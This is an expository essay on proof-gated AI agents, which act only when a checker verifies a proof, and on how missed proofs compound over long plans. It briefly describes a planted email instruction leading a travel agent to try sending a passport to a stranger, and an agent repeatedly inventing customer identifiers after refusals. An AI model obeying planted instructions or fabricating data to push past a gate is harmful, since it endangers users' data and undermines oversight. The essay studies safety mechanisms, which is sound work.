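# How missed proofs add up over long plans in agents that act only on proof

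## How a proof-gated agent works and what happens when no proof is found

A proof-gated agent is an AI system that departs from a safe default action only when a computer has checked a proof about the action it proposes. The design addresses an old problem in AI safety, which is that a system good at finding useful actions may be too complicated for anyone to inspect, so nobody can vouch for what it proposes. A short program can check a formal proof, even if finding it took great ingenuity, by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The designers can therefore leave the search for proofs to a powerful component they do not trust.

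*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early version of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber called the statement the program must prove the target theorem, and later authors have kept the name.

An agent that acts only on proof falls back on its default when it finds no proof. Over a long plan, the missed proofs can add up until the agent achieves little more than the default would have achieved alone. Whether this happens depends first on what happens at a single step.

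### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents the simplest form of the design. The agent makes one observation, o, and chooses one action, a. An action includes both what the agent does in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it ends up in, so rewriting its own code also counts as an action.

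The agent starts with a fallback policy, which assigns a default action d to every observation. It also has a model of the world in the form of a function EU, where EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. The agent never needs to compute this number. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory that is precise enough to prove things about. Similarly, one can prove that adding a positive term to a sum increases it without calculating the sum.

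A decision then takes four steps:

1. The agent observes o, and the fallback policy supplies the default action d.
2. An intelligent but untrusted component, the suggester, receives o. It returns either an error value or an action a together with a formal proof of the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d). The proof must use a fixed theory T, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. A small trusted component, the verifier, checks the proof.
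4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the suggester returned an error or an invalid proof, the agent takes action d.

Suppose the default is worth 0.5 and the suggester proposes an action worth 0.8. The agent gets 0.8 if the proof is valid, but only 0.5 if one line of the proof is faulty, even though the action is just as good. If the suggester proposes an action worth 0.2, through a bug or malice, the agent still gets 0.5, because no valid proof can accompany that action as long as T proves only true statements.

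Fallenstein and Soares propose a very modest default, "do nothing", which is "at least unlikely to destroy the world", and rely on the suggester for anything more ambitious. They also accept a suggested action that is only as good as the default, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a strict improvement.

### What the guarantee covers

The argument for this design is that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy if the theorems of T are true. When the agent takes the default action d, it does exactly as well as the fallback. It takes another action a only when T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d), and if T's theorems are true, that inequality holds. The argument assumes nothing about the suggester, so it applies however good or bad the suggester is, and even if it is hostile.

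The safety of a proof-gated agent depends on its theory, its model and its default action. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that the worst available action beats the default, so a verifier using that theory would approve the action. The agent also calculates expected utility (EU) from its own model, and if the model leaves out a side effect, a valid proof can permit a harmful action. Finally, an action proved to be at least as good as the default may still be bad if the default is bad.

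Even if all these premises hold, a useless agent can satisfy the guarantee. If the suggester returns the error value every time, the agent takes the default every time and the inequality holds with equality. The theorem is as true of this agent as of the best possible one. Computer scientists would call the guarantee a safety property, meaning that something bad (here, an action without a proof) never happens. The argument does not establish the liveness property that the agent eventually completes its task.

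Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, supply some simple bookkeeping that keeps safety and progress apart. Their certificates can rest on human approvals and access records as well as on formal proofs, so their setting is looser than a strict proof gate, but the arithmetic carries over. Consider everything an agent proposes to do. A share g of the proposals breaks the rules. Another share m is permissible but fails to get a certificate. If the certifier never passes an impermissible proposal, the share that actually runs, the executable yield, is

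y = 1 − g − m.

If 20 of 100 proposals break the rules and 30 are permissible but get no certificate, the other 50 run. A certifier that refused everything would raise m, the share of proposals that are permissible but uncertified, from 30 to 80 per cent and cut the yield to zero, yet it would still be sound. Liu Yanglet and colleagues require soundness as an axiom and expressly allow the certifier to miss permissible proposals, so their safety theorem holds whatever the value of m.

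If each proposal counts as one step that needs a proof, the first certifier produces 50 missed proofs, meaning steps for which no valid proof arrives. Only 30 of these are false rejections, or refusals of acceptable actions, and the other 20 are correct refusals of unacceptable ones.

### Proof-carrying contracts

A current design applies the same division of labour to AI agents that pay bills, book hotels and send documents on someone's behalf. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds on proof-carrying code (Necula, 1997), in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety and the receiving computer checks the proof before running it. The new design requires such a proof at every tool call.

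The parties sign a formal contract, which lists clauses that must hold at every instant and a goal that settles the contract. The agent then works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. With each call, it submits a proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because the agent could otherwise choose an easier one. Roughly, the agent must prove that the model of the tool covers the call and that every state the call might lead to, including intermediate states, satisfies the clauses. This must hold however outside services respond and whatever is true of the things the agent cannot see. If the proof checks, the call runs. If not, the call doesn't run and the agent gets an error message.

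The paper's running example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an agreed expert (an AI model with a fixed prompt), and it may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the call fails because no rating is on record. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books a night there for 900 euros with a valid proof. Later, an email with a planted instruction leads the agent to try sending the passport to a stranger's address, and that call fails too. Both calls failed because the statements that needed proof were false, so no proof of them could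 pass. The Airlock has no detector for bribes or planted instructions.

This gate can allow more than an ordinary rule would. A cap of 600 euros a night would also protect the budget, but it would block a plan to spend 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the next two, a total of 1,900. The proof gate allows that plan because each booking provably keeps the total within 2,000.

The Airlock departs from Fallenstein and Soares's design in two ways. First, the statement concerns the clauses and does not compare utilities, so a call can pass and still be pointless. Second, the default is more than inaction. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which waits, repairs the situation where it can, or closes the contract and refunds the money in escrow.

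Ciliberto and colleagues classify their guarantees as safety properties and write that, when the agent cannot supply a proof, "Task completion may then fail". In an appendix, they work through a badly isolated deployment in which the agent could cause a breach during any call. No call is then provably safe, so the gate refuses them all, and the system remains safe but cannot do its work. The design guarantees only one kind of ending: by the deadline on day 30, the Airlock starts either to settle the contract or to terminate it. This protects the family's escrow but may leave them without a trip.

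The paper reports no completion rates, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would get the trip booked. It offers theorems, a formalisation in Lean and worked examples, but no experiment in which an agent carries out tasks under a contract. It lists what such an experiment should measure, including completed tasks as well as violations and refused calls, so that a gate that rejects everything doesn't count as a successful defence. That seems the right test, and nobody can infer its result from the safety theorem.

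### Three causes of a missed proof

The agent may have no proof because the statement is false, because it is true but the chosen theory cannot prove it, or because a proof exists but the suggester did not find it in time.

**The statement is false.** The Belvedere booking is one example. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives a smaller one, from a programming system that can alter its own interpreter while it runs. Each change needs a Lean proof that it extends the language without changing existing behaviour. One change makes the expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while 1 + 2 remains 3. It comes with a proof, so the system accepts it. Another change would double every numerical result. Because 1 + 2 would then equal 6, no proof exists and the system rejects the change.

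Refusals of this kind can still block actions that would have turned out well, because a statement is false if it fails in any state the agent cannot rule out, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out. Suppose a booking costs 1,950 euros plus an unknown fee of up to 100, and the budget is 2,000. The total does not stay within budget for every possible fee, so the claim that it does is false and the gate refuses the booking. If the real fee is 20 euros, the booking would have been within budget. In that case, the agent can look up the fee first, which makes the claim true and provable with a line of arithmetic.

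**The statement is true, but the theory cannot prove it.** Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal theory of the usual kind that contains enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concludes that a Gödel machine, even with unlimited computing power, must ignore improvements whose value its axioms are too weak to establish. Suppose an action is worth 1 if the axioms of ZFC never lead to a contradiction and 0 if they do, and the default is worth 0.5. Most mathematicians would take that bet. But the target theorem is true exactly when ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore takes the default. Stronger axioms would help it, but a better suggester or more time would not.

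The toy case is contrived, and proofs about hotel budgets are nothing like it. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the barrier arises naturally when an agent wants to hand over to a successor that relies on proofs in the same theory.

**A proof exists, but the suggester did not find it in time.** A searcher that tries all strings of bits in order of length must try about a trillion before it reaches the first 40-bit string. At a million a second, that takes nearly 13 days, and 40 bits is very short for a proof. Real provers use far better search methods, but they also have limits. Schmidhuber notes that a realistic machine cannot profit from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within its time and memory.

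In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* the time limit is part of the request. A proof refers to a particular snapshot of the world, and the agent declares the number of rounds of the control routine, n, for which the proof must remain valid. If the Airlock has not accepted the proof within n rounds, the request expires. A larger n gives the agent more time but makes the statement it has to prove stronger, since the statement must hold in every state the world could reach in n rounds. Suppose a ticket costs 600 euros, the price can rise by at most 10 euros a round, and 650 euros remain in the budget. The statement that the purchase stays within budget is true for n = 5 but false for n = 6, so the agent has at most five rounds to find its proof.

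Even a very fast prover would not, in general, eliminate late proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if no program can decide every statement a contract gives rise to, then any safe gate that always reaches a verdict by itself must refuse some call whose statement is true. A fixed prover with a fixed time limit, joined to a checker, is such a gate, so under these contracts some false rejections will remain however good the prover is. The result does not establish how many, and the number could be small because many statements reduce to arithmetic that Lean handles automatically, lemmas about a tool can serve many calls, and language models now find formal proofs at scale.

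Some researchers on self-improving systems no longer require proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite themselves, calls the original proof condition an "impractical requirement", and relies on experiments to show that a new version performs better. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate. Under their assumptions about the tests, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays below a level the user sets. Both approaches suit systems whose improvement shows up only in noisy measurements, where a formal proof is hard to find, but both can accept a bad change.

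An agent that keeps the proof gate also cannot tell why an action was refused. The verifier finds only that a proof is invalid or absent, which is no evidence that the statement is false. The suggester could try to prove the opposite, EU(o, a) < EU(o, d), and if it succeeded, it would know to look for another action. If that search fails too, the agent still does not know whether it needs stronger axioms or more time, and it may spend its whole budget looking for a proof that does not exist.

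## The argument that certified progress decays towards the default

A single missed proof costs an agent one good action. The guarantee that Fallenstein and Soares give covers only that single choice, not what becomes of a plan when a proof fails to arrive halfway through. To get from one lost action to the claim that long plans achieve little more than the default, one needs five premises:

1. Every step of the plan needs its own proof.
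2. Each step gets a valid proof within its budget with the same chance, p, which is below 1.
3. The chances are independent, so a miss at one step makes a miss at another neither more nor less likely.
4. A missed proof is final. The agent takes the default at that step and never returns to it.
5. The task pays only if the agent completes every step. An unfinished plan is worth exactly what the default would have been worth.

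### The chance of finishing

Two steps both get proofs with chance p × p, and all n steps get them with chance p^n. In that case the agent finishes and receives V_plan. Otherwise it receives V_default, the value of following the fallback policy from the start. Its expected value is therefore

p^n V_plan + (1 − p^n) V_default = V_default + p^n (V_plan − V_default).

The last term is the agent's expected gain over its default. Each extra step multiplies it by p, so it tends to zero as the plan gets longer. Suppose the default is worth 0.5, the finished plan is worth 0.8 and p is 0.95. A 20-step plan then has an expected value of 0.61, and a 100-step plan 0.502.

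The chance of finishing, p^n, falls as follows:

| Steps that need a proof (n) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.599 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.358 | 0.122 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| 69 | 0.4998 | 0.029 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest plan that can be finished with probability s as ln(s)/ln(p) steps, for language models that make independent errors at a constant rate and never correct them. The same formula applies to missed proofs under the premises above. The chance of finishing drops below one half at 7 steps if p is 0.9, at 14 steps if p is 0.95 and at 69 steps if p is 0.99. A prover that misses one proof in a hundred instead of one in ten can thus support plans about ten times as long. But to finish a 100-step plan nine times in ten, the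 agent can miss only about one proof in 950 steps.

Longer plans are often worth more, but their value rarely grows fast enough to offset the decay. Suppose a finished plan gains one unit over the default for each of its steps, and an unfinished one gains nothing. The expected gain is then n × p^n. At p = 0.95 it peaks at 7.2 units, for plans of 19 or 20 steps, and falls to only 0.6 units for a 100-step plan. To keep the expected gain from shrinking, the value of finishing would have to grow by more than 5 per cent with every added step, or by a factor of 169 over 100 steps.

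A better reply is that p need not stay constant. Suppose the chance of a miss is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance of getting every proof then never drops below one half, however long the plan. So a risk at every step doesn't guarantee the decay if that risk shrinks fast enough, and an agent that got better at proving things as it went along might escape it.

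The chance of getting a proof can also differ between steps. If it is p_k for step k, the chance of finishing the plan is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n. One necessary step that can never get a proof makes this product zero, so the plan is certain to fail even if it has only three steps.

### What the task pays for

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the task rather than proofs. For example, three jobs might each have 100 steps and p = 0.95.

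In one job, the agent moves a company's records to a new system, and the company can switch over only when all 100 tables have arrived. This job fits the premise. The agent has a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing, and the gain over the default decays geometrically as the number of tables grows.

In another case, the agent pays 100 unrelated invoices. A missed proof leaves one invoice for a person to pay and doesn't affect the others. On average the agent pays 95 of the 100, and it would pay 950 of 1,000. The average loss stays at 1 − p, or 5 per cent, rather than compounding as the number of invoices grows.

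In the last, the agent lays a water pipe outward from a reservoir, connects one house at each step and stops for good at its first miss. It connects house k only if the first k steps all get proofs, which happens with chance p^k. The expected number of houses is the sum of these chances,

p + p² + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p).

As n grows this levels off at p/(1 − p), which is 19 houses at p = 0.95 and 99 at p = 0.99.

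| Steps (n), at p = 0.95 | Chance of moving all the records | Invoices paid, on average | Houses connected, on average | Share of houses connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.358 | 19 | 12.2 | 61% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 95 | 18.9 | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 950 | 19.0 | 1.9% |

The pipe job shows why "certified progress decays towards the default" is ambiguous. As the plan gets longer, the completed share shrinks towards zero, but the completed amount does not, and 19 households have running water that the default would not have given them. Whether that counts as decay depends on whether one cares about the share of the project completed or the number of houses supplied.

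Real tasks mix these types, and the same performance can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot system, with no proof gate, that scores well for partial completion on some household tasks, such as storing food, but seldom completes them. It succeeds at least once on 88 tasks but in all ten trials on only 11. Part of the difficulty is that one step can succeed in a way that spoils the next. For example, a grip that works for fetching a bottle may be wrong for pouring from it.

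A plan may also need fewer of its steps than it lists. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 jobs in simulated business software, again without a gate. After excluding two groups of chains in which no model passed many of the longer ones, they found that the models passed 74.4 per cent of the 20-job chains. Multiplying the models' success rates on the single jobs had predicted 41.4 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the marking, which checks the last job and only those earlier results that it depends on. Successful runs typically made 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job. (The models' successes on different jobs also tend to go together, which is a matter for the independence premise.)

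The benchmark's failures are just as sensitive to the scoring rule. Of the 219 failed runs on those chains, 169 left the software in the correct final state and failed only in reporting the answer. Nearly all of these were in two of the nine simulated environments. If the benchmark scored only the final state, the pass rate would be 94 per cent.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally what happens when a gate can never approve a necessary step. It places a policy check between language models and their tools. A single Lean proof, completed in advance, establishes that the checking program applies the policy correctly, so individual calls don't carry proofs as they would under a strict proof gate. In one deployment, the policy allowed agents to read records but not to change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, but it stayed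 at about 75 per cent in the telecom domain, where such tasks rarely require changes. The gate was equally strict in both cases, and the loss depended on whether the task needed an action the gate refused.

### What the default does to the plan

The default action affects the steps already done as well as the current one. It can pause, end or reverse the plan.

Waiting does the least damage. *AGM* (2026) describes a robot whose verifier runs as a separate service and gives verdicts weaker than proofs. If the service fails, the robot holds, retries after a pause and uses a timeout to break a deadlock. Waiting turns into abandoning when time runs out. For example, one subgoal involving a button has a 20-second limit, after which the trial ends and the subgoal counts as incomplete.

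If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, an agent that could wait and retry indefinitely would always finish. At p = 0.95, it would need about 105 attempts to complete 100 steps. But whether a new attempt has an independent chance of success depends on why the last one failed. An agent that lacks the necessary axioms could retry forever without finding a proof.

Waiting can also make the proofs harder. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if the fallback policy lets the agent search for proofs again later, their design becomes essentially Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the target theorem then compares the proposed action with a default that includes the agent's own future choices, and they show that such a theorem is very hard for a suggester to prove. A more capable default can therefore lower p.

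**Abandoning** ends the plan but keeps what the agent has already achieved. The formula for the pipe, with its 19 houses, applies if each finished step has value by itself. If the steps have value only together, the agent has wasted its effort, and stopping some plans halfway is worse than never starting them.

**Undoing** returns everything to how it was before the plan started. The travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues comes close when it terminates and refunds the money in escrow. If an agent dug up its pipe after a missed proof, the third job would turn into the first, with a 99.4 per cent chance that none of the 100 houses would have water. Undoing is attractive for safety because it leaves nothing half-built, but it is possible only while every step is reversible.

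If the agent starts again each time its progress is undone, and each attempt at a step has an independent chance of success, it eventually finishes. The expected number of step attempts is (1 − p^n)/(p^n(1 − p)). At p = 0.95, that is a tolerable 36 attempts for a 20-step plan, but about 3,360 for a 100-step plan. An agent that merely waits after a missed proof needs about 105 attempts for the same 100-step plan. Both agents miss proofs equally often, but the waiting agent keeps its finished work after a miss, while the other loses it and has to start again.

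*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of undoing with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic chains. The model got a step wrong about 4.9 per cent of the time. An exact checker examined each finished chain, and if it found an error, the model discarded all 16 steps and began again. The paper predicted 2.23 runs per completed chain and measured 2.08. By the formula used for that prediction, a 100-step chain would take about 150 full runs.

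Some gates leave the agent to choose what to do next. In another of their experiments, on simulated customer service, Sankar and colleagues' gate returned only a notice that the call had not run. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 34 of 620 cases, or 5.5 per cent. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, they did so in 48 of 526 cases, or 9.1 per cent. Most refused actions were therefore never carried out, often rightly, since many of them broke the rules. But refusals seldom stopped agents from completing the task. Agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the gate, 68.9 per cent with bare refusals and 70.9 per cent with the explanations. Evidently many of the refused actions were unnecessary, or the agents found another way to complete the task.

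### Missed proofs and execution errors

Researchers know the formula p^n mainly from studying agents that have no gate and fail by getting a step wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it roughly fitted data from the research organisation METR on software and research tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

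In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, for every model examined. With the typical value Hamilton estimated, an agent that completes half of all tasks of some length would complete about 35 per cent of tasks twice as long and about 6 per cent of those ten times as long. A constant rate would give 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, likewise treat independent errors as a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed. None of these data concern missing proofs, so they can't show how proof-gated agents behave, but they suggest some caution about extending a curve from short plans to very long ones.

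The same curve can describe both execution errors and missed proofs, which are very different events. In an execution error the agent takes a wrong action, whereas a missed proof stops it from taking an action that may have been good. *RoboVerify* (2026) combines the two in a formula for how reliably robots recover from a failure. It counts a round as reliable if the robot neither makes an irrecoverable mistake nor stalls, and the chance of a reliable round compounds over the recovery. This is reasonable for measuring only whether the robot finishes, but any account of safety needs to count a stalled robot separately from one that has dropped a pan of hot oil.

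Execution errors also spread. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up a number at each turn and adding it on. One mistake makes every later total wrong, even if all the later additions are right, whereas a refused step would have left the total unchanged. The best model in their main experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on its first step but was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. When the researchers planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own, except for those that reasoned before answering.

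Zhao and colleagues work out what each kind of mistake costs when an agent may try again. In their model, an imperfect verifier sometimes rejects correct steps and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Suppose the agent proposes a correct step 95 per cent of the time, and the verifier rejects 20 per cent of correct steps and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. Of all proposals, 76 per cent are correct and accepted, and 0.5 per cent are wrong and accepted. The agent needs about 1.3 attempts per step, which is a modest cost. But the share of accepted steps that are wrong is 0.5/76.5, or about 0.65 per cent, and over 100 steps the chance of at least one wrong step is

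1 − (1 − 0.0065)^100 ≈ 0.48.

In this example, nearly half the plans go wrong because the verifier accepts some wrong steps. If it accepted none but still rejected a fifth of the correct ones, the agent would still need about 1.3 attempts per step, and no plan would go wrong. With unlimited fresh attempts, the number of extra attempts caused by false rejections grows in proportion to the plan's length, while the risk from wrong acceptances compounds with each step. This is the best case for a proof gate. If the theory is sound, its verifier accepts no false target theorem, so the agent can avoid errors by taking longer.

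Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) argues that in hospital administration a visible pause for approval takes seconds, while an agent that wrongly reports success can leave a patient's record missing or false. Abrich's wrapper for agents that operate ordinary software relies on rules and on reading back saved records, which is weaker than proof. In 52 runs of administrative work, a strict version that refused by default cut the runs with unnoticed errors from 32 to 1, but it also cut the runs that agents finished correctly without help from 20 to 6. It handed the other 45 runs to a person, although the work was correct in 17 of them. Spending somebody's time on those 17 runs seems worthwhile to avoid 31 hidden errors in medical administration, but it would not be for sorting holiday photographs.

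Delay can eventually be as bad as failure, because agents have limited time and can waste it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that invents a customer's identifier, has its call refused, and keeps trying new invented identifiers until the task is stuck. In most of the settings the survey discusses under "verifier tax", agents complete fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

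A gate that automatically approves an agent's action after repeated refusals turns some of its missed approvals into execution errors. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports experiments with this kind of rule, using a gate that also falls short of proof. The gate could stop an unsafe action three times and then allow it. Automatic approval rescued only one episode in one setting and made no difference to success in the others.

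### Which premise each remedy attacks

The remedies for the decay change a premise of the argument and keep its arithmetic. One is to require proofs only at irreversible steps instead of at every step, which makes n smaller. Abrich uses the same reasoning to limit the number of false vetoes. Another is to certify the whole plan before acting. This replaces many separate proofs with one, so a missed proof occurs before the agent has done anything that could leave it stranded.

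If an agent reuses certified subplans, p is no longer constant, because the agent should seldom miss the proof for a routine it has already proved safe. If the agent can retry, a missed proof is no longer final. How much retrying helps depends on whether misses are independent, because misses with a common cause tend to recur. Resuming from the last certified state also means that a missed proof isn't final, and it changes the default as well, since an agent that misses a proof at step 80 keeps its progress from the first 79 steps.

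## Whether missed proofs are independent, and what retrying can repair

The third of the five premises is that misses are independent, and the fourth is that each miss is final. Neither is likely to hold exactly. Misses with a common cause tend to fall in the same plans, so more of the other plans stay intact. But a common cause also makes a second attempt at a proof more likely to fail like the first.

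### Shared and fresh variation

Suppose an agent finds proofs for 90 per cent of its steps on average, but its tasks come in two kinds. In half of them, it finds a proof for every step. In the other half, it has a 0.8 chance of finding a proof for each step. If every plan has 50 steps, the agent finishes all the easy plans and almost none of the hard ones, or about half overall. Using the average chance of 0.9 for every step would put the share of plans finished at only 0.5 per cent.

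More generally, if p varies between tasks but is the same for all steps of one task, the chance of finishing is the average of p^n over the tasks. Since p^n is a convex function of p, this average is at least the nth power of the average p, by Jensen's inequality. Tasks with a high p contribute nearly all the completed plans, and tasks with a low p don't reduce that number.

For a smoother example, let p follow the Beta(9,1) distribution, which has density 9p⁸ between 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.9. The chance of finishing is then

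∫₀¹ p^n · 9p⁸ dp = 9/(9 + n).

| Steps (n) | p = 0.9 in every task | p varies between tasks, with mean 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.310 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.009 |

The chance of finishing still tends to zero as plans get longer, but doubling the length of a long plan now roughly halves that chance instead of squaring it. An agent that finishes 15 per cent of its 50-step plans may not be very useful, but it finishes about 30 times as many as the simple formula predicts.

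The risk of a miss also falls as a plan proceeds. After k proofs in a row, the chance of missing the next one is 1/(10 + k), which is 10 per cent at the start, 2 per cent after 40 steps and 1 per cent after 90. The risk falls because the hard tasks drop out and those still running are mostly easy, not because the agent gets better at proving things. The same sorting could explain some of the falling risk that Ord came to accept in the data on ungated agents. Here, though, the risk falls too slowly to stop the chance of completing a plan from decaying as plans get longer.

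Variation does not help in this way if each step draws its own p independently. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the chance of finishing is again 0.9^n. Within a single plan, unequal steps slightly lower the chance of finishing compared with equal steps with the same average. If 25 steps are certain to get proofs and 25 have a chance of 0.8, the plan finishes with chance 0.8^25, or 0.0038, compared with 0.0052 if all 50 steps have a chance of 0.9.

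So the size of the decay depends on whether the hard steps are concentrated in the same plans. In a proof-gated agent, some causes of missed proofs should concentrate them this way. If an axiom or tool model that a task needs is missing, the gap will affect many steps of that task but not other tasks. Luck in the proof search is more likely to vary from step to step.

Dependence can also work against the agent when each proof it finds uses up computing time that another step needs. Suppose a plan has 50 steps but enough computing time for only 45 proofs. If the agent looks for the proofs in random order, each step has a 90 per cent chance of getting one, but the plan never finishes.

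### The claim that correlated errors speed up the decay

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concludes that agents' success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, and attributes this to positively correlated errors, since an agent that takes a wrong turn tends to persist in it. The study ran ten open-weight language models, with no proof gate, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two control programs, which gave 23,392 completed runs. Under the simpler control program, average success fell from 76.3 per cent on the shortest tasks, which take a person up to five minutes, to 52.1 per cent on the longest, which take two hours or more.

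If the success rate of each step stays the same, positive correlation has the opposite effect. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps. When both have success rate p and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

At p = 0.9, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.9 if they are perfectly correlated. With more steps, correlations between pairs no longer determine the chance that all of them succeed. But Lin and colleagues prove that this chance is at least the product of the step success rates if success at each step is uncorrelated or positively correlated with all earlier steps having succeeded. The Beta example is one case of this result.

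If a single error ruins the task, any errors that follow it do no extra harm. Suppose each step has a 95 per cent chance of success as long as nothing has gone wrong. A 20-step task then has a 36 per cent chance of success, whether the agent gets every step after its first error right or wrong. Repeated errors lower the average accuracy of the later steps without changing the share of flawless runs.

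Independence does matter when the agent can recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of 95 failed runs, illustrates this with a small model. An agent enters a damaged state at 3 per cent of steps, and then has a 5 per cent chance at each step of failing for good. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 10 per cent if it never recovers from damage, and about 60 per cent if it has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step. An agent that stays confused loses these chances to recover, which may be what Khanal and colleagues have in mind.

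The paper's figures do not clearly show completion rates falling faster than geometric decay predicts. It tests for this by treating long tasks as four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of the short tasks, so geometric decay predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0 per cent, for the long ones, but it completed only 22.2 per cent. However, eight of the ten models completed more long tasks than the same rule predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, completed 62.6 per cent against a prediction of 29.5. The medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice the length of short ones, fit the claim a little better, with six of the ten models below the prediction.

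The exponents are also rough guesses. The long tasks take a person at least 30 minutes, which is six times the limit for a short task. With an exponent of 6, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19.0 per cent and that model beats it too. (Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, as the paper itself points out.)

Where success does fall faster than geometrically, a simpler explanation is that longer tasks have harder steps. With the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1 per cent on the shortest tasks to 25 per cent on the longest. This suggests that the long tasks were hard from the start, because there was no earlier subtask from which an error could have spread. Khanal and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign of correlated errors.

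### How error rates change along a run

If one miss ends a plan, what counts is the risk at each step among plans that have had no miss so far. Wang and colleagues call this risk λ_k for step k and write the chance of finishing as

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_n),

which is exact for any kind of dependence. Several experiments from 2026 show how agents' reliability changes along a run, but all of them measured execution errors, and none used a proof gate.

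The most careful of these studies is by Lin and colleagues. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, play 134 simulated household games in 512 runs of at most 50 steps each. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the distance to the goal, as computed by the simulator's built-in planner. Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives a 49.0 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without an error, but the true figure was 62.2 per cent. At 50 steps, the product was 13.9 per cent, about half the true figure of 27.4 per cent.

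Some of this correlation arose because some games are harder than others. The measured correlation fell from 0.079 to 0.035 when the researchers compared only repeated runs of the same game. In another test, they gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, and the correlations were close to zero in three of the four conditions. Largely unrelated steps seem to fail roughly independently.

Other evidence suggests that risk rises during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine language models, most of them now old, on four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps. In the long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal infers that the risk of failure grows during a run. But the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, which rarely recovered, so it would fall even if the risk of a first error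 stayed the same at every step.

One of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence. The agent must follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of every chain of two or four links, 87 per cent of those with eight and 13 per cent of those with 16. If the risk per link were constant, as the simple formula assumes, it would have reached the end of about 76 per cent of the 16-link chains, so the formula overestimates success on this task.

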